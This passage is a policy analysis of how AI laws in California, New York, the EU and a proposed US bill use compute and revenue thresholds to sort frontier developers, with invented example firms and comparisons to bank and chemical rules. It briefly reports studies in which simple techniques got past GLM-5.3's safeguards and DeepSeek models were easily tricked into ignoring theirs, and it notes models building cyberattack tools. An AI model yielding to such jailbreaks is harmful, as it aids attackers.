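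A new office in the Department of Financial Services, New York's bank and insurance regulator, will receive the reports and write detailed rules. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement, and the attorney general can sue large frontier developers for other violations. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main duties National Law Review describes in California are already in effect. There, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and only the attorney general can seek civil penalties.

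### Four companies under both laws

The following four companies are invented. Suppose that all four operate in both states in 2027, and that each model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost its developer more than $100 million in compute.

| Company | Largest training run | Revenue in 2026 | Duties in 2027, both states | Main duties under the RAISE Act as passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrel, a supermarket chain | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $40bn | None | No |
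| Dunlin, a start-up with no product yet | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $0 | Basic | Yes |
| Siskin, a research subsidiary | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $10m; its group earned $30bn | Full | Yes |
| Plover, a fast-growing developer | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $250m | Basic | Yes |

Petrel has high revenue, but its model is far below the compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so its revenue doesn't matter. If it trained a model above that threshold, the full duties would apply immediately, because the laws count its grocery revenue as well as its AI revenue.

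Dunlin would have met the original spending test that New York gave up, because investors paid for its training run. It has sold nothing, so it now has only the basic duties, and neither law sets a fine if it neglects its reports. It could stay in that position for years if it kept raising money.

Siskin cannot rely on its own low revenue to stay in the lower tier, because both laws add the revenue of any company that controls it, is controlled by it or shares its controlling owner. Dunlin would stay in the lower tier even if a large technology company owned part of it, unless the stake gave that company control. The UK's accountability regime for financial firms instead applies its revenue tests to each company separately.

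Plover's revenue is $100 million in the first quarter of 2027 and doubles each quarter, reaching $800 million in the fourth. Its revenue for the year passes $500 million in August, but both laws count only the previous calendar year's revenue, so its duties stay the same through 31 December. By then its revenue is running at $3.2 billion a year. On 1 January 2028 it becomes a large frontier developer, and neither law gives it a grace period. It needs a published framework in both states. In New York it also needs a disclosure statement before it can continue developing or operating its models there.

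A developer can leave the upper tier as quickly as it enters. If Plover's revenue fell to $480 million in 2028, it would leave the tier on 1 January 2029, whereas a US bank has to stay below its threshold for four quarters in a row. A developer with revenue close to $500 million could move in or out of the upper tier every year.

### Arguments over the revenue test

Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it exempts smaller companies that are "less likely to develop powerful models". That is a good reason for an exemption, but the compute test already exempts companies that don't develop such models. The revenue test matters only for companies that have trained, or are training, a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

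The argument from cost is stronger, though weaker than it is for small banks. A developer that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training can afford to write a framework. But if the cost of a given amount of compute halved every year, a $200 million training run would cost $25 million after three years, and much smaller companies would cross the compute threshold. The revenue test would then give relief to companies that needed it, but it would also leave a larger number of powerful models without a published framework.

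Revenue is also easier to verify than compute. A company's accountants already calculate it, and nobody has to decide which parts of a training run count. A developer knows on 1 January which category it will be in for the whole year. Outsiders can check a listed company's figure, though usually not a private start-up's.

Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, argued that the law's requirements should depend on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. In a letter that the committee's September analysis reproduces, they cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small firms can build influential and potentially risky models. They also quoted a warning from Bommasani and colleagues that tests based on the whole company can miss important developers and cover large companies from other industries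 that are only experimenting with AI.

SB 53 mostly avoids the second problem because a company must meet both tests, as Petrel's case shows, but it does not avoid the first. The trade groups overstated their point when they wrote that the bill excluded smaller developers, since those developers have basic duties. Still, the public would learn very little about a dangerous model from the basic report. The groups represent large companies that would carry the full duties, so they have an interest in seeing smaller rivals carry them too, though that doesn't make their argument wrong.

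A revenue threshold can also take effect too late, because revenue measures past sales and a model can be dangerous before anyone buys it. If Dunlin never released its model and used it only to speed up its own research, it would earn nothing from the model, so it would not have to send California any assessment of the risks of internal use. Large frontier developers must send these assessments because, as the committee noted, the most serious risks may appear well before release.

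New York's original spending test would have handled this case better, since a developer spends the money before or during training. The first draft of the RAISE Act also required a company to publish a safety protocol before a training run that would make it a large developer. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

### California's yearly review of the definitions

Each year, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether companies can tell early and easily if a definition covers them, whether outsiders can verify the answer, and which thresholds other governments use. If a federal law adopts a definition, the department must follow it as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53.

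The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Through its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology invited public comments until the end of May 2026. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* page listed no filed report.

The department can only recommend changes to the definition. The July 2025 version of the bill would have let the attorney general make them by regulation, much as the European Commission can move the AI Act's threshold. The enacted law leaves any change to the legislature, so the $500 million figure could stay in place for years, as the Federal Reserve's bank thresholds have. Neither state indexes the figure to inflation.

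The July version also required the attorney general to alert the legislature if developers with fewer resources might create substantial catastrophic risk, and to propose a way to manage it. The enacted law omits this duty. It acknowledges that smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed, but it directs the department to keep the upper tier for "well-resourced" developers. The department could recommend a lower revenue threshold or a lower tier that depends on capability. Proposing full duties for Dunlin would be harder to reconcile with those instructions.

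New York's office must report every year from 2028 and may recommend changes to the law. It can add reporting requirements by regulation, but the Act gives it no express power to change the revenue threshold.

### Federal commitments and coverage by name

The main federal measure of 2026 uses no threshold. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump (*Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Open Magazine). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, with both internal and external audits.

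In substance, these commitments resemble a bank's governance duties more than SB 53 does, since they call for audits and board oversight. But they cover only the six companies that signed. Microsoft, which Anthropic's letter on SB 53 counted among the frontier laboratories, is not one of them. A new developer that trained a powerful model would not automatically be covered, and the signatories have no legal duty to keep their promises. Basu (2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

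A list of names is quick to draw up and clear about who is on it. The Financial Stability Oversight Council also names firms, but it has to apply a legal test and give reasons, and it can name a firm that objects. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. If it did, officials would need a rule for adding and removing companies, or the list would soon be out of date.

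Any federal law on frontier developers would raise the same question, and the answer would matter more if the duties were heavier than California's. If Congress made developers wait for official approval before each large training run, the delay could cost a company far more than publishing a framework does. Under a revenue test, Dunlin could keep building while its larger rivals waited.

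## Small developers with highly capable models

A small developer with a highly capable model can escape most duties in current AI laws if the compute used to train the model or the developer's revenue falls below the legal threshold.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was roughly:

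6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of California's and New York's. Yet V3 was close to the best models of its day. It scored 94.1 on a composite of four benchmarks in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

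Developers can now get much more from the compute used to train V3, which is an older model. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, had released a model called GLM-5.3-Flash by the end of August 2026. According to *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* (李, 2026), the model uses 18 billion parameters at a time and had a pre-training corpus of about 30 trillion tokens. One pass through that corpus would take about 3.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, almost exactly what V3 took. The true total is higher because this estimate leaves out reinforcement learning. Z.ai charges about a tenth as much for the model as for GLM-5.2, its leading model in June, and reports improvements in several abilities.

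### GLM-5.3 under the current laws

Z.ai's larger model, GLM-5.3, is a harder case for lawmakers because it has a plainly dangerous ability. When Z.ai announced the model on 14 August, the company said it would delay the public release of the weights by two weeks for safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)).

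*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattack tools without human help, five months after Anthropic announced the first model able to do so. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but others have found similar abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

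Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2 and credits the gains to reinforcement learning and other later training, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. If the base also learned from about 30 trillion tokens, it would have needed about 556 billion active parameters to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Models of this design typically use a small fraction of their parameters for each token. Unless the later training used an enormous amount of compute, GLM-5.3 is therefore below the compute threshold in California and New York, and would not subject Z.ai to even the basic duties there. It is less clear whether the model falls below the EU's threshold, which it would reach with 56 billion active parameters.

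### Which leading developers would have passed the revenue test

Even if GLM-5.3 had passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, Z.ai would not have been a large frontier developer when it released the model. The next table applies the $500 million revenue test to five developers, using each one's revenue in the calendar year before it released an early leading model. The choice of model is a judgement. The US figures come from press reports and company statements, and the Z.ai figure comes from *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (Yicai Global, 2026).

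| Developer | Model | Revenue in the previous year | Above $500m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | About $28m | No |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | About $100m | No |
| Google | Gemini 1.0, December 2023 | Over $280bn (parent company) | Yes |
| xAI | Grok 3, February 2025 | Little of its own, but over $2bn at X, which had the same owner | Yes |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | About $107m | No |

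OpenAI and Anthropic, two of today's strongest developers, would have been in the lower tier at best. The compute test would probably have excluded GPT-4 as well, since outside estimates of its training compute are around 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. xAI would have passed the revenue test only because both states count the revenue of companies under common control.

Under this test, OpenAI would have been in the upper tier by January 2024, because its revenue grew to around $1 billion in 2023. Anthropic could have stayed in the lower tier much longer. Its annualized revenue was about $100 million at the start of 2024 and $1 billion at the end. If it grew at a steady rate, its total revenue for the year was about $390 million, and Anthropic would not have entered the upper tier until January 2026, almost two years after it released Claude 3 Opus.

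Z.ai would meet the revenue test sooner. It earned about $142 million in the first half of 2026, but by August its cloud platform's revenue was running at $1.6 billion a year, according to Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026). Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) explains that the company calculated this rate by multiplying its August sales by 12, and that the rate had been $1 billion in early July. If monthly sales stayed at August's level, Z.ai's revenue for the year would pass $500 million in early October and reach about $890 million by the end of December. The company would then meet the test on 1 January 2027, four and a half months after announcing GLM-5.3.

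A company that sells nothing would never meet a revenue threshold. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025, before it had a product. Either sum could pay for a very large training run, though this doesn't prove that either company has done one. Z.ai had little revenue when it raised HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) in July 2026. It spent more than twice as much on research as it earned in sales in the first half of that year.

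### How quickly others catch up

Nobody publishes a regular measure of how far small developers are behind large ones. The nearest substitute is how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag behind closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open and closed models by taking an open model's score on a general index of ability and counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. By 3 December no open model had beaten its score, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

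Other measurements give longer lags, especially for cyberattacks:

| Measurement | What it covers | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

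The UK institute's figures come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. These figures suggest the gap narrowed. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry calculated a longer October lag for GLM-5.3, but this does not show that the gap widened again, because the two organisations used different tests.

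Public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but by 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can prepare for questions they have seen, so a regulator should give the private tests more weight. All these comparisons use models that the public can buy or download, and the leading companies may have stronger ones that they have not released.

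Some open-weight developers are large. Amazon is among the richest companies in the world, and its model is further behind than Moonshot's. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in July 2024, by Raschka's measure. These figures measure how soon an ability spreads beyond the first company to reach it, and the next company may also be very large.

The cost of reaching a given level of ability also falls over time. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated from models released between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to reach today would take 10<sup>25</sup> in about 27 months. Their range of 5 to 14 months per halving means this tenfold fall could take from about 17 to 47 months. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost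 in dollars further.

### Why training compute can understate what a model can do

Better training methods explain only part of the mismatch between compute and ability. A developer can also use distillation to gain some of a stronger model's abilities for much less than they cost to develop. New York dropped the rule that would have covered the more expensive cases of distillation. A developer can instead start from a model that someone else has trained. If it counts only the computation it did itself, it will leave out most of the total used to produce the final model.

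Using more computation to answer a question, by working on it for longer or making several attempts, often improves a model's performance without further training. Ansari gives the hypothetical example of an ability that might need 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that does more work for each answer. Software that lets a model use tools and keep notes can also make it more capable.

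### The case for concentrating on the largest developers

Much of the evidence supports lawmakers' choice to focus on rich companies. The most capable models in AISI's cyber tests have always been closed, and the leading closed developers now have very large revenues. In July, a joint test by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a wide gap between Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 and the best US models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 also failed to take full control of the target in any of 41 software exploitation tasks, whereas the best models did so in about 20 (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

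Defenders gain time when smaller companies reach a dangerous ability later than the first company does. While Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos Preview model, selected organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. If the first company to reach a dangerous ability has to test for it and report what it finds, governments will usually learn of the danger before smaller companies reach the same ability.

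Revenue may also follow capability closely enough for the current test to work. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on capability, since developers need revenue to attract further investment. Z.ai's sales rose by 60% in under two months. On this argument, a developer that earned little for long would struggle to pay for its next model.

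Finally, extra duties on small developers might achieve little. A columnist at Lawfare called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to put more effort into securing their own and private systems. A US state would have trouble enforcing a penalty against a company in Beijing. If the state lowered its threshold, the small developers that complied would mostly be American, and models like GLM-5.3 would still be available to download.

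These arguments are stronger on which developer reaches an ability first than on which one makes it dangerous. A company that arrives six months later with poor safeguards may do more harm than the leader. If it releases the model's weights, it cannot withdraw them, ban a user or repair a safeguard in the copies people have downloaded. The average score can also hide a serious risk. Kimi K3 was far behind on the simulated network, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and an attacker may need to succeed only once. The network had no active defenders, so a real company with good security would be harder to attack.

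The economic argument doesn't apply to developers that rely for money on investors, such as Safe Superintelligence, or on a wealthy owner. A legal duty can also be useful apart from its penalties, because cloud companies and large customers might refuse to host or buy a foreign model whose developer had published no safety tests.

### Alternative triggers

Bommasani and colleagues group thresholds by whether they measure the developer, the cost of the model, its performance or its impact. The revenue test measures the developer and the compute test measures the cost of the model, but lawmakers have several other options.

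| Trigger | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending on AI research | Well-funded developers with no sales | Small teams that build cheaply on other models |
| Results of capability tests | Any model with a tested dangerous ability, whoever made it | Models that nobody has tested, and dangers without a test |
| Distance behind the best models | Companies that catch up quickly | Dangerous models that the leaders have long since overtaken |
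| Number of users | Widely used models | Unreleased models and uncounted downloads |
| A minimum duty for all developers | Small and large developers alike | Dangers that a light duty does not bring to light |

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposed regulating companies according to characteristics such as their spending on AI research. The duties would cover the whole company, including what it does with models it never releases. Like New York's original spending test, this would reach an investor-funded developer before it had any sales. Coverage would depend heavily on the threshold. Z.ai, for example, spent 2.1 billion yuan on research in the first half of 2026, a yearly rate of roughly $620 million, so a threshold of $500 million would include it but one of $1 billion would not. Research spending is also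 harder to check than revenue, because companies differ in what they call research and in whether they buy or rent chips.

Capability tests come closest to measuring what worries lawmakers. Such a test would have identified GLM-5.3 regardless of its compute or its developer's revenue. But someone has to decide what counts as a pass. Kimi K3 would fail a test that required it to match the best models on average, but pass one that required a single complete attack. AISI also thinks its results slightly understate open models' capabilities, because its staff did not try to get the best possible performance from them.

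Running such a test can be cheap. AISI estimated that one attempt at the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, so ten attempts would cost less than $500. Experts still have to build the test and replace it when models become too capable for it, and a biological test may need more care and secrecy than a small company can manage. A government institute could do this work for all developers. A bigger difficulty is that thieves could steal a model before its developer had tested it.

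*Frontier AI Auditing* defines a frontier model as one no more than a year behind the state of the art. It recommends a basic level of audit for all such models and, soon, a stricter level for the companies closest to the state of the art. This definition would include Kimi K3.1 Pro, Ergo and GLM-5.3, and would have included DeepSeek-V3 on its release. But like a compute threshold tied to the largest training run, it can stop covering a model that is as capable as it ever was. If closed models keep advancing, GLM-5.3's cyber abilities will be more than a year behind by about April 2027, and anyone with a copy will still be able to use them.

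A threshold based on user numbers is of little help when a few criminals might misuse a model. Nobody knows how many people use an open-weight model, since they can copy it and run it in private.

Financial regulators in the UK and Australia require even the smallest firms within their accountability regimes to have an accountable executive. California and New York also set minimum duties for AI developers, but only for those that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the duties do not include testing for dangerous abilities. Lawmakers could instead require any company that releases a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations to run a short set of standard tests and send the results to a regulator. This would cover DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, which were both trained with roughly three times that many operations. Most of the models tested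 would be harmless, so the tests would have to be cheap, and a company would face heavier duties only after a worrying result. Lawmakers would also have to lower the threshold as training became more efficient.

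## Whether the reasons for lighter rules on small firms hold for frontier AI

The table compares the main rules that sort firms in finance, chemical safety and AI. The last row is a U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), proposed by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

| Rule | What it sorts | Indicator | How tests combine | Automatic or by decision | Delay before duties | How the line moves |
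|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank categories | Banking groups | Assets and four other risk indicators | $100bn in assets, then any one test | Automatic | Four-quarter average, then up to about a year | Fed or Congress must act |
| EU small banks | Banks | Assets and eight other conditions | All nine, to get relief | Automatic, but supervisors can exclude a bank | Four-year average of assets | Change in EU law |
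| EU small insurers | Insurers | Premiums or claims reserves, and risk limits | All, to get relief | Insurer notifies; supervisor can object | Relief ends after two failed years | EIOPA reports on the criteria by 2030 |
| Global bank surcharge | Banks | 13 indicators | Weighted average | Formula, with rare overrides | About two years | Scores are shares of a yearly total |
| US nonbank designation | Financial firms | Ten factors, no set values | Officials weigh them together | By decision | No set period | New guidance |
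| EU digital gatekeepers | Companies and their platforms | Turnover or market value, and users | All three criteria | Presumption, then decision | Six months after designation | Change in EU law |
| US process safety standard | Chemical processes | Pounds of a listed chemical | Each chemical alone | Automatic | No averaging | OSHA rulemaking |
| EU chemical rules | Sites | Tonnes of a substance | Sum of fractions | Automatic | No averaging; a brief excess can count | Change in EU law |
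| UK senior managers regime | Companies | Assets managed, revenue and others | Any one | Automatic; FCA can move a firm up | One year, often after a three-year average | Three lines rise with prices every five years |
| Australian accountability regime | Firms | Total assets | One test for each type of firm | Automatic | Uses latest annual figures | Minister's rules |
| EU AI Act | Models | Training compute or capability | Either | Presumption, plus decision | Notice within two weeks | Commission can amend |
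| California and New York | Developers with affiliates | Compute and revenue | Both | Automatic | From 1 January after the revenue year | Legislature must act |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Developers with affiliates | Compute, revenue and AI spending | All three | Automatic | 90 days | Officials can only raise it |

In finance, meeting a single criterion is usually enough to put a firm under stricter rules. A US bank with more than $100 billion in assets moves into a stricter category if any one indicator is high enough, and an EU bank loses its relief if it fails any one condition. The global bank score is an exception, because low figures can offset high ones. Under the US laws on AI, by contrast, a developer has the full duties only if it exceeds the threshold on every measure.

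Rules with financial thresholds tend to use averages and grace periods, unlike most rules with hazard thresholds. California and New York start with compute, which resembles a hazard measure, but then wait for a full calendar year of revenue. Financial thresholds rise over time where they adjust automatically or regulators propose that they should. For AI, people disagree about whether the threshold should rise or fall.

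Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would be "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would be "very large" if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Large developers would publish a risk framework and hire an auditor to check each year that they follow it. Very large ones would also have a licensed private verifier judge every six months whether their safety practices are adequate, according to King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

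The bill adds up revenue instead of averaging it, and recalculates the total every month. After the law's first year, a developer that crossed both the revenue and spending thresholds in mid-March would count as large on 1 April and need a framework by 30 June. But a developer with no sales would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, wants either revenue or spending to be enough for the "very large" tier. The tier below it also leaves out developers that spend heavily but have no sales.

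### Does harm grow with the size of the developer?

The larger a bank is, the more other people lose when it fails. The same is true of an AI developer if the danger is that its service stops. Harm from misuse doesn't rise with the developer's size in the same way, because attackers can choose which model to use, including one from a small developer.

Kestrel and Pell Labs, the two invented developers, have equally capable models, but Kestrel has 400 million users and Pell has one million. Suppose 40 people want to use such a model to make a virus, and Kestrel's safeguards stop 99% of those who try its model while Pell's stop half. If all 40 use Kestrel, the expected number of successes is 0.4. If ten of them switch to Pell, the expected number is 5 at Pell and 0.3 at Kestrel, so the smaller company accounts for nearly all the expected harm.

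AI developers' safeguards differ in practice. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that, in US government tests, DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack or trick into ignoring their safeguards than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Some dangers still grow with the size of the developer. A large developer can run many more copies of a model in its own data centres, so losing control of it there could do more damage. That supports extra duties for large developers, but it does not justify exempting small ones from testing for misuse.

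### What compliance costs an AI developer

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, the most demanding version then under negotiation. The nonprofit assumed five extra staff would test a model for three months or more, at San Francisco salaries. It added the cost of outside evaluators and a flat €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The euro totals below sum these costs.

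| Training compute | Investment per model | Compliance cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | €61m | €0.82m | 1.34% |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | €234m | €0.98m | 0.42% |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | €1,993m | €1.41m | 0.07% |

Compute rises a hundredfold from the first row to the last, while the compliance cost rises by about 70%. The cost is therefore largely fixed, as it is for banks, and small compared with the investment.

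Compliance costs are a larger share of the cost of training alone. The Future Society's figure of €457 million for GPT-4 covers the purchase of chips and other hardware, energy and a year of staff. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives $41 million for GPT-4's training run, from Epoch AI's database. Compliance would have cost about 0.2% of the investment but nearly 3% of the training run. It would be about 2% of the cost of a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which Heim and Koessler priced at $70 million in mid-2024, according to *SB 53 FAQs*.

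The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, so it had a reason to choose low figures, and it left out the cost of delaying a release. But many of its assumptions raise its estimate. Official estimates for other rules may be too low as well. The American Enterprise Institute's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* asked chatbots to act as compliance officers. Two of them estimated that a California risk-assessment rule would take 400 to 580 hours in its first year, while the official estimate was 120. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, and that rule comes from privacy law. Still, if the true cost for AI models were five times The Future Society's figure, it would be under 0.4% of the investment at 10<sup>26</sup> operations but about 7% at 10<sup>24</sup>.

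Some larger cost estimates in the public debate concern different laws. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion piece, cites industry estimates that compliance adds about 17% to the cost of AI systems. Its examples are state rules on products such as hiring tools, not duties on frontier developers.

Compliance costs will probably shrink relative to training costs at the frontier and grow relative to them behind it. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that the cost of the final training run has grown 3.5 times a year since 2020, which would take large runs past $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. But by 2026 a developer could match a 2023 model for less than $10 million, even if the original training run had cost several times as much. The Future Society's lowest figure for compliance costs, about $900,000,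 would be 18% of a $5 million run. The fixed-cost argument for lighter rules is therefore weak for companies at the frontier and much stronger for those a few years behind, which are also the most likely to fall below a compute threshold already.

AI itself may reduce the fixed cost of compliance. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI systems to take over much of the testing, monitoring and reporting, which would reduce large firms' advantage. Although they place themselves on opposite sides of the wider debate about regulating AI, they jointly propose rules that take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. However, such rules would also delay the duties of developers whose models were already dangerous, and AI agents cannot do physical security work such as guarding a data centre.

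### Are regulators short of staff?

Bank supervisors ration their time because they oversee thousands of banks, but few companies train frontier models. *SB 53 FAQs*, a defence of California's bill written before it passed, named only OpenAI and xAI as developers known to have exceeded both 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in revenue.

A lower threshold would create more work. The Future Society counted two models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations in December 2023. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* cites an Epoch AI count of 30 by early 2025. That is still far fewer than the number of banks, and one developer may have made several of the models.

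Expertise is the harder problem, because regulators and developers want to hire the same people. The highest salary The Future Society found for a researcher who attacks models to test them was about €425,000, in an Anthropic job advertisement. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have given CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, $100 million a year. Spread across 20 developers, that would pay for about ten such researchers per developer at that salary, with nothing left for other costs.

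The current bill relies on private verifiers, which the Commerce Department would license. Each developer would choose its own verifier, so a strict one might lose customers. King expects competition and the threat of losing a licence to encourage good work.

With so few companies, a regulator could also adapt duties to each one instead of relying on tiers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development in the UK. Limited staff is a reason to choose carefully which models to examine, but it is not a reason to choose them by revenue.

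### Does a lighter tier help competition?

Regulation can drive out small software firms. O'Keefe and Frazier cite research finding that the EU's data protection law led about a third of the apps on Google's store to exit. One person can build an app, but a company that wants to compete at the frontier must first pay for an enormous number of chips. Saving it €1.4 million in compliance costs will rarely decide whether it enters the market.

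A frontier developer also has little reason to stay below California's threshold. If the full duties cost $1.5 million a year, a developer with $490 million in revenue would save only 0.3% of its revenue by not growing past $500 million. Developers are therefore less likely than banks to bunch just below the threshold, unless lawmakers add duties that slow training or releases.

Regulatory relief could matter more to a company that builds cheaply on another developer's model. It would also let that company save money by skipping tests its larger rivals must run.

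### What makes leniency safer in banking

Supervisors can apply lighter rules to small banks partly because other protections limit the damage when one fails. US deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank for each type of account ownership, and banks pay for it through premiums. Most customers of a failed small bank lose nothing, so customers of other banks have little reason to start a run.

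AI developers do not pay into a comparable fund for victims. A start-up with $30 million could cover only 3% of a $1 billion accident, much as West Fertilizer's insurance covered only a small part of the damage the company caused. Lawmakers could require insurance, but insurers would struggle to set the premium.

Regulators can use the long record of bank losses, including thousands of failures, to estimate how often small banks fail and what each failure costs. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes. Incident reports will help with smaller accidents and near misses, but Bommasani and colleagues point to low compliance with mandatory reporting in other fields, such as the reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines.

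Authorities can often close a small bank on a Friday and reopen its branches under a new owner on Monday, but closing an AI developer does not remove copies of its model from other people's computers. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would work best if the model ran only on its developer's servers. The bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the power would presumably not cover smaller models.

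Finally, even the smallest bank must have a licence, hold capital and let examiners in, so lighter governance rules remove only part of its supervision. In California and New York, a developer whose models all stay below 10<sup>26</sup> operations has no duties under the frontier AI laws, although ordinary laws on fraud and negligence still apply. The EU comes closer to the banking model because it sets some documentation duties for general-purpose models below its systemic-risk threshold.

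### Training compute and a tonne of chlorine

Training compute is more like a quantity of hazardous material than like a bank's assets. A developer can measure it before anything goes wrong, and it does not depend on the company's sales or headcount.

The main difference is that chlorine's toxicity doesn't change, so the EU's 10-tonne limit keeps covering the same danger. The compute needed for a given ability, however, halves about every eight months, on Ho and colleagues' estimate. At that rate, a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to fall to 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> after two years to cover the same abilities.

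Bank thresholds also become outdated, but slowly and in the opposite direction. Over five years, a bank threshold would have to rise by about 28% to keep pace with 5% annual growth, while a compute threshold would have to fall by a factor of about 180 to keep covering models of the same capability.

The FRONTIER Act would require officials to account for improvements in training methods when they review the thresholds every two years, but it would only let them raise the thresholds. King argues that officials should also be able to lower the compute threshold.

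Chemical regulators also set different limits for different substances, such as 100 pounds for phosgene and 10,000 for ammonia. California uses the same compute threshold for every general-purpose model, although Bommasani and colleagues note that models for different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set a separate threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

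Chemical rules apply to any business that keeps the material on site, so they cover a water plant that stores chlorine as well as the factory that makes it. Rules based on training compute apply mainly to the company that trained the model. They generally don't cover someone who downloads a dangerous model, even though that person then has the whole hazard.

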